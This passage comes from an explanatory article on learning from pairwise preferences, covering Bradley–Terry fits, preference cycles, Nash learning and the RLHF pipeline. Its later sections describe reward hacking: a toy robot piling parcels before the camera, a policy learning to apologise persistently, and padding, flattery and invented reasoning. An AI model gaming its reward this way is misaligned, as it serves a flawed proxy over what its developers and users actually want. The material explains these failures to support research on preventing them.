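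With enough data, the pooled fit ranks attempts by their Borda count, the chance that a random judge prefers the attempt to a random alternative from the dataset. This can favour attempts that nobody likes much. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of judges score long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, another third at 0, 1 and 4, and the final third at 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average score, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against either of the other lengths, so the fit ranks them first.

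The Borda count also changes with the mix of alternatives. Shirali and colleagues estimated how political groups in the United States would score the answers to 1,519 survey questions, then ranked the answers under different mixes. Changing the mix altered the ranking on 20% of the questions and the top answer on 9%.

Pooling can create a cycle from judges who are each perfectly consistent. If one judge ranks the attempts A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Any single ranking can satisfy at most two of these three preferences, so the three pooled rates can't add up to more than 200%. Random errors of the Bradley–Terry kind don't raise this limit. The rates in the 70% cycle add up to 210%, so pooling alone can't explain it.

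One possible explanation is that the judge changes criteria between comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses this idea to build cyclic test data from rated chatbot replies. For example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty.

### What the fitted scores mean

Pukdee and colleagues prove two theorems that explain these results. The first is the result behind the earlier example of a strong and a weak policy: the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for each task, the chosen and rejected attempts come independently from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$. The reason is that the odds of A being the chosen attempt in a pair of A and B are then

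$$\frac{p_+(A)\,p_-(B)}{p_+(B)\,p_-(A)} = e^{R(A) - R(B)}, \qquad R(\tau) = \ln \frac{p_+(\tau)}{p_-(\tau)}$$

These are Bradley–Terry odds, with the log density ratio $R$ as the score. For example, suppose the rejected attempt is A, B or C with equal probability, and the chosen attempt is A 70.5% of the time, B 26% and C 3.5%. Among pairs of A and B, A is chosen 73% of the time, as it would be by a judge who scores the attempts 3, 2 and 0. Two independent sources could not produce the 70% cycle, because differences in $R$ always add up to zero around a loop.

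The Bradley–Terry model holds if the chosen and rejected attempts are independent, but independence isn't necessary. For example, if a developer draws two attempts from one policy and a Bradley–Terry judge picks the winner, the model holds even though the chosen and rejected attempts are generally not independent. The theorem's converse is therefore weaker, saying only that whenever the model fits, some pair of independent sources would give the same win rates.

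The second theorem describes what happens when the model does not fit. Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons between attempts $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ the actual win rate of $i$ over $j$, and $\hat p_{ij}$ the win rate that the scores predict. With unlimited data, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij} \left[ p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}} + (1 - p_{ij}) \ln \frac{1 - p_{ij}}{1 - \hat p_{ij}} \right]$$

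The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the prediction is from the truth and is zero when the two agree. If some set of scores fits every pair, all the divergences can be zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, and the weights determine which errors count most.

In the 70% cycle, equal scores give a divergence of 0.082 on every pair. When A–B comparisons are ten times as common, the fitted divergence falls to 0.002 on that pair and rises to 0.170 on each of the other two, and the weighted average falls to 0.030.

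### Larger networks do not remove the error

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study how much this misfit costs DPO, whose policy implicitly gives each attempt a score. They add up the log-odds around a triangle of attempts and call the result the curl:

$$\text{curl} = f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A)$$

Here $f(A,B)$ is the log-odds that the judge prefers A to B. Let $I$ be the average of the squared curl over random triples of attempts. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when $I$ is zero. If it is not, even an unlimited network has some loss above that of a perfect predictor, and Wills and colleagues prove that this excess is between two limits:

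$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\, I \;\le\; \text{smallest possible excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{I}{24}$$

The lower limit requires all actual and predicted win rates to stay between $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$. For the 70% cycle, with attempts drawn uniformly and independently, the actual excess is 0.055, between the limits of 0.022 and 0.060. A larger network can represent more complicated scores, but it still gives each attempt only one score.

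The model can also fail without any cycle. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 73% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time. The order is consistent, but the log-odds are 1, 2 and 2, so the curl is 1. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive. Spreading the misfit evenly over the three pairs preserves the order but gives gaps of 0.67 between A and B and 1.67 between B and C, instead of 1 and 2.

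Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a network's features determine which disagreements it can detect. A network that can't tell A from C must score them equally, so it misses a real difference but also doesn't encounter the cycle. In their experiments, which used ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human verdicts on chatbot replies, the total misfit was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. If each set of features includes the previous one, adding features can't by itself increase the misfit, because a perfectly fitted network could ignore the extra ones. The increase must then have another cause, such as imperfect fitting.

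### How often verdicts form circles

A judge who compares each pair of three attempts once and answers at random produces a circle of verdicts (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) 25% of the time. A Bradley–Terry judge produces one by chance 13% of the time when neighbouring attempts are 1 apart in score, and 3% when they are 2 apart.

The rates for language-model judges fall within this range. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models compare long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for Llama-3-8B on chatbot replies. These figures alone don't distinguish true cycles from random error. To do that, a developer would have to repeat the comparisons in each cycle and check whether all three win rates stay above half.

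Many circles may come from the judge favoring an answer because of its position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) removes verdicts that depend on presentation order. Among the triples that still had a verdict on every pair, at most 1.7% formed circles, and four of the eight test conditions had none. But the filter left few triples in some conditions. One had only 117 of 800 left, so a true rate of about 2.5% could still have produced no circles. The filter probably also removed many close pairs, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that circles are more common among items of similar quality.

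Comparable rates for people are hard to obtain from preference datasets, because the data can't contain a circle if each attempt appears in only one pair. The joke and sushi data don't help, because Dong and colleagues derived each person's verdicts from that person's ratings or ranking, so no individual could be inconsistent. The misfit they measured comes from pooling different people's verdicts. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a long debate among researchers over whether individuals have cyclic preferences at all.

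### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos and colleagues propose doing without scores. They train a preference model, a network that reads two attempts together and predicts which one the judge will prefer. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. They then look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy:

$$\pi^\star = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

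Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers an attempt by $\pi$ to one by $\pi'$. The formula describes a game in which two players each submit a policy and try to win the comparison. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching to another policy. Kaufmann and colleagues also call it the "von Neumann winner".

In the 70% cycle, the solution is a policy that produces A, B and C equally often, which wins exactly half the time against any opponent. A policy that always produces A loses 70% of the time to one that always produces C. If the preference model is accurate, this solution doesn't depend on how often the judge compared each pair.

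The equilibrium also changes gradually as the population of judges changes. In another of Munos and colleagues' examples, three groups of judges each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent, and the three preferences form a cycle. If the groups' shares are about 30%, 35% and 35%, the equilibrium produces the three replies 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. A policy that maximises a fitted score always gives the same reply, and a small change in the groups' shares can switch it to a different one.

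Training works as follows:

1. The current policy makes an attempt, and an opponent makes another from the same start. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy.
2. The preference model estimates the probability that the current policy's attempt wins.
3. The policy is rewarded by this probability minus one half, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

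If the blend contains none of the reference policy, the method becomes self-play, in which the policy competes only with itself. Munos and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the method with the blended opponent, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, so the method doesn't need to store earlier policies.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. The best version beat a policy trained by standard RLHF 59.8% of the time, while self-play beat the same policy 48.9% of the time. Of the five versions with more of the reference policy in the blend than the best one, three won between 50% and 56%, and the two with the most won 44% and 28%. A policy trained only to beat the reference policy did so 94% of the time but won 15% of its comparisons against the RLHF policy. Munos and colleagues warn that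 the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because the methods used different learned models and the settings were not carefully tuned.

The method has several drawbacks. Each update needs two attempts, and the preference model has to read both, which is difficult when attempts are long. The policy may also have to behave randomly, so two users with the same request can get quite different results.

For an agent that should maximise its return, a more serious problem is that win rates don't measure how much better one attempt is than another. In the earlier example with returns of 3, 2 and 0, a policy that produces A 63% of the time and C otherwise narrowly beats one that always produces B. If only these two policies are available, Nash learning without a penalty picks the first, although its expected return is lower. Nash learning doesn't recover the average score of mixed judges either. In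 the example where A wins 53% of the pooled verdicts, the policy it learns always produces A.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a ranked part and a cyclic part. This keeps a score for overall quality, but someone still has to decide what the policy should do about the cyclic part.

### Modelling several kinds of judge

A developer can instead fit a separate score for each kind of judge and then choose how to combine the scores. This requires knowing which verdicts came from the same kind of judge.

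Anonymous verdicts may not be enough to explain why judges split, even on a single pair. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split can mean that every judge is unsure, that the judges form two firm and opposing camps, or that every judge sees a tie but has to pick a side. More verdicts of the same kind can't distinguish these cases. Researchers can detect ties by letting judges abstain, and can find the camps by asking the same judge twice.

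In the mixed population above, two judges disagree about A and B 50% of the time, but a judge who answers the same question twice changes the verdict only 13% of the time. If all judges were alike, both rates would be about 50%. A few dozen repeated questions would be enough to see the difference, provided judges don't remember their first answer. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.

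It is less clear whether many different pairs can reveal the types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result that pairwise verdicts can't identify the types and that rankings of at least three attempts are necessary. A ranking shows several preferences of the same judge, whereas anonymous pairs don't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of exactly two Bradley–Terry judges is identifiable except in rare special cases. Counting unknowns shows how this is possible. Three attempts give only three win rates for five unknowns, which are two score gaps for each judge and the split of the population between them. Five attempts give ten win rates for nine unknowns.

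This result requires two judges who follow the model exactly. The learner also needs accurate win rates for many pairs drawn from the same set of attempts, which a dataset with one verdict per pair can't provide. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method using only anonymous verdicts can recover the ranking by average score for every population, though they say extra assumptions may help.

A single language model can also act like several different judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes cycles in models' choices to several hidden rankings, and uses a mixture model to recover those rankings from pooled choices.

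If the developer knows each judge's type, a panel can recover the average score. In the 60–40 population, a representative panel has three judges who favour A by 2 and two who favour B by 5. When all five agree, the log-odds for A are $3 \times 2 - 2 \times 5 = -4$, exactly five times the average gap of −0.8. But they agree on only about one pair in 600. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on the pairs and reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree. The developer can instead train a reward model for each type, average their scores, and use the average to relabel the pairs. This uses all the data but requires training and storing several models.

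### When one score is good enough

Much of this extra work may bring little improvement. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of judge, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations, and trained reward models on their verdicts on chatbot replies. An ordinary reward model, trained on anonymous verdicts, agreed with the true average score on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on unanimous verdicts raised this to 93.9%, but they had to keep asking one judge of each type about every pair until all three agreed.

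Jahan and colleagues rated answers on nine criteria, including completeness, coherence and factual accuracy, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which of two answers people preferred from the differences between the answers' ratings. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of the ratings, so it can't represent a cycle. It predicted people's choices about as well as leading language models that read both answers together. This suggests that the extra freedom of a pairwise judge brought little benefit on this task, though it doesn't prove that people's preferences are free of cycles.

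A true cycle may also do little harm when each pair is compared equally often. In the 70% cycle, the three attempts then get equal scores, so the penalty in standard RLHF keeps the policy at the reference policy. Uneven sampling is dangerous because it produces unequal scores from the same cycle, and training then favors some attempts over others.

One score is therefore a reasonable default when a program measures the true return of whole attempts, or when judges mostly agree. It is riskier when groups of judges want different things. A developer can check for this with little extra work by recording who gave each verdict, repeating some questions, and comparing all three pairs in a sample of triples. Refitting the scores with different weights on the pairs shows whether the ranking of the best attempts depends on how often the judge saw each pair.

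## Learning a reward first, as RLHF does

If one score per attempt describes the verdicts well enough, a developer can train a reward model to predict that score and use it in place of the missing reward. The judge then compares a limited number of pairs, while the agent can learn from any number of new attempts. This is nearly necessary for language models because, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), direct human feedback on the huge number of responses produced in training would cost too much.

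### The procedure

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline for language models. With the checks that a careful developer would add, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting policy, usually a model already trained to imitate good replies. Keep a frozen copy as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
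2. Have the policy make pairs of attempts, collect a verdict on each pair, and set some pairs aside.
3. Fit the reward model $\hat r$ to the remaining verdicts with the logistic loss.
4. Count how often the reward model gives the chosen attempt the higher score on the pairs set aside.
5. Train the policy to earn a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
6. Ask a judge other than the reward model to compare the new policy's attempts with the old one's.

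Step 4 can prevent a wasted training run. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains agents to respect people's privacy, language models that hadn't been trained as judges picked the reply people preferred in 43% to 52% of 200 held-out pairs. After training, the best of them reached 83%. Rewards from an untrained judge left the policy worse than it was before training. The same untrained judge became the strongest source of reward once it could also read human annotations for each prompt.

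Step 5 usually relies on a policy gradient method. In the version that Ono and colleagues use, the policy makes $K$ attempts from the same start, and the reward model scores them all. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average:

$$A_j = \hat r(\tau_j) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat r(\tau_k)$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the delivery robot's attempts A, B and C score 3, 2 and 0, their advantages are 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. The verdicts leave a constant undetermined for each start, but it cancels out in the advantages.

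Offline training usually replaces these new attempts with a large collection of attempts that no judge has compared, according to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The reward model labels each step in the collection, and an ordinary offline algorithm learns from those labels.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

The policy in step 5 maximises

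$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(\tau)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right]$$

averaged over starting states. The first term is the predicted reward of the policy's own attempts. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, which grows as the new policy favours attempts that the old one rarely made. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. It is separate from the judge's rationality constant, although papers use the same letter for both.

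The penalty is easy to compute, because the environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio. What remains is a sum over the agent's actions:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ln \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

There are two reasons to use the penalty despite this drawback. Ono and colleagues give the usual one, that the penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the kind of attempts the reward model learned from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the penalty helps a language model keep the abilities it acquired before this stage.

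When the environment leaves nothing to chance, the best policy for this objective has a simple form, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses in its analysis:

$$\pi^\star(\tau) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy makes attempts A, B and C equally often. With $\beta = 3$, the best policy makes them 48%, 34% and 18% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the shares are 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%, and with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy nearly always makes A. An attempt that the reference policy never makes has zero probability under the best policy at any $\beta$, which is another reason to start from a policy that sometimes succeeds.

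### Where the modern form came from

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues used no reference policy. Their agents, which controlled simulated robots and played Atari games, began by acting at random, so there was no earlier behaviour worth preserving. People supplied new verdicts throughout training, which protected against errors in the reward model.

Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy made attempts and learned from the predicted reward. The second cut pairs of clips from those attempts and sent them to a person to compare. The third refitted the reward model to the verdicts collected so far. On the robots, a quarter of the verdicts were on clips from the untrained policy, and the person was asked for verdicts less often as training went on.

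Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the hired judges typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. Their instructions were to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. They were therefore meant to judge the return within each clip, which is also what the software fitted.

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each learned from its own random resample of the verdicts, with about 37% of the data held out for validation. The system normalised the networks' outputs and averaged them. To choose which pairs to show people, it drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and picked those on which the networks disagreed most. Training allowed for 10% of the answers being random.

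Christiano and colleagues tried to remove every other clue to the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and kept episodes from ending early when a robot fell over.

On eight robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human verdicts per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Verdicts from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward were at most about twice as efficient as human verdicts, and on some tasks no better. With 1,400 of the program's verdicts, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward. On one task, a four-legged robot, agents trained on human verdicts did much better than those trained on the program's. The human judges were told to prefer clips in which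 the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

Atari was harder. People gave 5,500 verdicts per game, and separate runs used the program's verdicts.

| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or nearly matched with 3,300 of the program's verdicts |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Nearly matched with the program's verdicts, but learned more slowly; with human verdicts, the Qbert agent never passed the first level |
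| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a great deal but never matched |
| Enduro | Better with human verdicts, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car |

Agents trained on human verdicts usually performed as well as those trained on the program's verdicts, or slightly worse. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences between the two mean little.

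The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward function existed, judging the clips themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 verdicts, given in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and the Enduro car learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers estimated that 5,000 verdicts cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, and concluded that cheaper feedback would save little more.

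### What happened when they took parts away

In the most important test, Christiano and colleagues collected about as many verdicts as before, but all at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Early clips show a beginner's play, so a reward model fitted to them captures only part of the true reward. Once the policy has learned to return every ball, it spends its time in situations that the judge has never seen. The researchers concluded that feedback should generally continue during training.

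When the judge in the robot tasks compared single moments instead of clips, training would have needed many more comparisons to match the original results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per second of video.

Another test replaced verdicts with the true total reward of each clip and fitted the network to those numbers. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than using verdicts, even though the numbers contain more information. This was probably because the rewards vary so much in size that the totals are hard to predict. On Atari, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

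Choosing questions by disagreement was less useful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also found no gain from it in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and went back to choosing pairs at random.

Ibarz and colleagues also changed the starting point by having their agents imitate human players before learning from up to 6,800 verdicts per game. On six of nine games, adding even the smallest number of verdicts beat pure imitation. Verdicts alone led to no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where an agent acting at random almost never reaches anything worth comparing. Language-model developers also train with imitation before verdicts, for much the same reason.

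### How this relates to RLHF

The language-model case fits the general setting exactly, whether a reply counts as one action or many. Ono and colleagues score the whole reply, which amounts to treating it as a single action in a one-step task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) instead treats each token as an action. The state is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, each new token determines the next state, and the reward comes at the end.

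Both descriptions give a reply the same probability, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They therefore have the same objective and best policy. The token-by-token description is needed when the model uses tools, because the attempt then includes text the model didn't choose, such as a search engine's results. In that case, $\pi(\tau)$ includes only the probabilities of the model's own tokens.

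Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons between attempts, and the judge need not be human. RLHF, in the broad sense that Kaufmann and colleagues adopt, uses human feedback, including feedback other than comparisons. The two overlap when people compare attempts. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses the name RLHF more narrowly, only for the classical case of a language model trained against a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

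### When a good predictor trains a bad policy

Held-out pairs test the reward model on attempts the old policy made. Training then searches for attempts with the highest predicted reward, including those the reward model scores too high.

Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy makes attempt A, with three deliveries, 49% of the time and attempt B, with two deliveries, another 49%. In the remaining 2%, it makes attempt X, in which it piles up the parcels in front of the camera and delivers none. The true returns are 3, 2 and 0, but the reward model was trained on few verdicts on X and scores it 4. Among pairs of different attempts from this policy, the reward model still scores the better one higher 92% of the time. The table adapts an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* and shows the best policy for the penalised objective as the penalty weakens.

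| Policy | A | B | X | Predicted reward | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 2.53 | 2.45 |
| $\beta = 1.5$ | 63% | 32% | 5% | 2.73 | 2.53 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 70% | 9% | 21% | 3.12 | 2.28 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 14% | 0.1% | 86% | 3.86 | 0.43 |

From top to bottom, the predicted reward keeps rising, while the true return rises a little and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. A strong penalty prevents the collapse but also keeps the policy from improving much, and no value of $\beta$ in this example brings the true return above about 2.53. Correcting the score of X would solve the problem, and a few verdicts comparing A with X might be enough to do that.

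Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern in language models in 2023. They used a strong "gold" reward model in place of the true reward and trained policies against weaker reward models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recounts that the predicted reward kept improving as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward peaked and then fell.

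In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model was trained on medical questions, and its score on a separate test (the gold score) peaked at 31.2% around step 240. The score it was training on kept rising, to 72%, but the gold score had fallen by step 600. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. These rewards came from written lists of criteria instead of pairwise verdicts, so the problem isn't limited to Bradley–Terry reward models.

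A policy may exploit a trivial flaw in the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy learned to apologise persistently, and training eventually collapsed.

Yang and colleagues also found a poor fit when they compared fitted rewards with true ones on two tasks with a simulated walking robot. The fitted rewards bunched together in the middle of the range, and a policy chosen with them earned much less than one chosen with the true rewards. They tested only one family of policies, so the result is better evidence of the poor fit than of how much other methods would lose.

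A decline isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an equal error on every attempt is harmless, and argues that the effect of errors depends on how they relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. It also cites an analysis of methods that choose among a model's replies without retraining it, which found that the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors.

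A reward model that ranks every pair of attempts correctly can still push the policy the wrong way. Suppose attempts A, B and C should score 3, 2 and 0, but the reward model gives them 3, 1.4 and 0. B's advantage, which is its score minus the average, changes from 0.33 to −0.07, so training makes B less likely when it should make it more likely. Ono and colleagues attribute much reward hacking to such flipped signs. Their method estimates how far the last layer of the reward model would have to change to flip each sign, and gives less weight to attempts whose sign flips easily. In most of their tests on summaries and general instructions, it beat the alternatives according to a gold model, which stands in for human judges.

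Averaging several reward models also helps, but Ono and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a policy can still exploit a mistake that all the models share. For example, three reward models trained on images from the same camera may all overrate the pile of parcels.

### Reward models that teach slowly

A policy can learn slowly if the reward model gives its attempts nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the predicted reward over the attempts that the current policy makes from one start. When this variance is low, the attempts' advantages are close to zero and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this lower bound ten times as large.

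A reward model can be accurate and still have this problem, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. The model may give widely spaced scores to attempts the policy almost never makes and nearly equal scores to the ones it makes often.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a strong reward model supplied the "true" reward. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of pairs, some from the policy itself and some from a public dataset of other models' replies. They built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave the replies similar scores. The table shows four of the six, with scores normalised to the same scale.

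| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on other models' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model improved the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the fitted models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Because there were so few reward models, and one was built to be an extreme case,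 these correlations illustrate the effect but don't establish how strong it usually is.

The reward model's accuracy matters more as training goes on. Razin and colleagues found that the true reward levels off sooner with a fitted reward model and may then decline. They also tested four public reward models on several policies. Training with the highest-variance model increased its predicted reward the most, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

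Public leaderboards miss much of this, because they test reward models on replies from other sources. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the reward model to find one good reply among four. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 replies, their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. When 17 reward models were each used to train a policy, the benchmark could identify the weak ones, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar policies.

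Some of the highest-scoring reward models trained poor policies. These reward models had started from a different language model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the trained reward model. Step 4 of the procedure should likewise use pairs produced by the policy, and the developer should check how far apart the scores are as well as how they rank the attempts.

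### Watching a training run

Predicted reward can rise whether or not the policy is improving, so a rise is not evidence of success. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on an open language model, plots it alongside a reward-model score on prompts outside the training set and the average length of replies. Scores on new prompts show whether the policy has merely adapted to the training prompts, but they can't reveal a mistake in the reward model if that same model produces them.

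A developer can detect a decline in the policy by regularly having a trusted judge compare its latest attempts with those of an earlier version. If the judge starts to prefer the earlier version, the developer can go back to it. Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly make only a few passes over the prompts because they fear such a decline.

Changes in style, such as longer replies or a phrase that appears in most of them, give an earlier warning and are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, flattering agreement and invented reasoning as typical ways the predicted reward diverges from the true one. It also reports that refitting the reward model to new feedback slows this divergence but helps less each time.

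### Beside rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers now often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead of a reward model. A program checks the final answer or runs the code, and the policy earns a reward only if the result is correct. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in Mellum 2's data had an unambiguous check, so its developers did not need a reward model whose noise could overwhelm the reward signal.

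Pairwise reward models are still used for open-ended tasks, where programs can't determine which reply is better. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) and *Step 3.5 Flash* both describe reserving them for such tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes scoring each response with a program or a reward model, depending on the task, and training Nemotron 3.5 Super on both kinds of reward together.

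A classical reward model takes one attempt and outputs a number. Newer generative reward models are language models that reason in words about two replies before judging them. NVIDIA trained one for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) by reinforcement learning on data that included human preferences. It lists the strengths and weaknesses of both replies, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a pairwise judge compares every pair of replies to a prompt, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 replies. Step 3.5 Flash and Nemotron 3.5 Super instead compare each reply with a fixed one, which takes only 16. In Step 3.5 Flash, the reward is a reply's estimated win rate against the fixed reply, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula.

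A win rate can't exceed 1, which limits what a policy gains from one very high score. But the gains also shrink as the policy pulls ahead. Moving from level with the fixed reply to one point ahead raises the win rate by 23 percentage points, while moving from five points ahead to six raises it by 0.4. A policy whose replies score far above the fixed reply therefore has little left to learn from, which is the problem of low reward variance again. The fixed reply should come from a model about as strong as the policy.

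Developers also add fixed rules to the learned reward. Step 3.5 Flash received no reward for a reply with invented citations or overconfident claims. While its reward model was being trained, a second model lowered the reward for correct verdicts reached by faulty reasoning. Rufus-Air, Step 3.5 Flash and both newer Nemotron models had a length penalty or a brevity bonus, which suggests that long replies are still an easy way to raise a learned reward.

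DeepSeek went further with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and dropped conventional reward models that output a single number. On tasks that are hard to check, the policy acts as the judge, scores attempts against written criteria, and improves at judging through the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Because the policy judges its own attempts, the judge and the agent may share blind spots.

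Pairwise reward models currently play a secondary role in training agents for long tasks. The final training of Nemotron 3.5 Super drew on several specialist models. The agentic specialist was trained only on tasks in which the system could execute the agent's actions, and it supplied 35% of the prompts in the first stage. The conversation specialist was trained mainly with pairwise comparisons and supplied 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second. Rufus-Air's last training stage used a pairwise reward, but it left out agentic prompts and those with detailed instructions because the reward model did not reliably detect whether a reply met complex requirements.

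## Training the policy directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the ranked pairs without first fitting a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it for language models, treating a whole reply as one action. In standard RLHF, a reward function and a penalty for leaving the reference policy together determine the best policy. DPO reverses this relation. Any policy is the best one for some reward function, so training can adjust the policy until the rewards it implies fit the judge's verdicts. When attempts have many steps, the reversal is exact only under certain conditions, which some agents' tasks don't meet.

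### Deriving the loss for attempts of many steps

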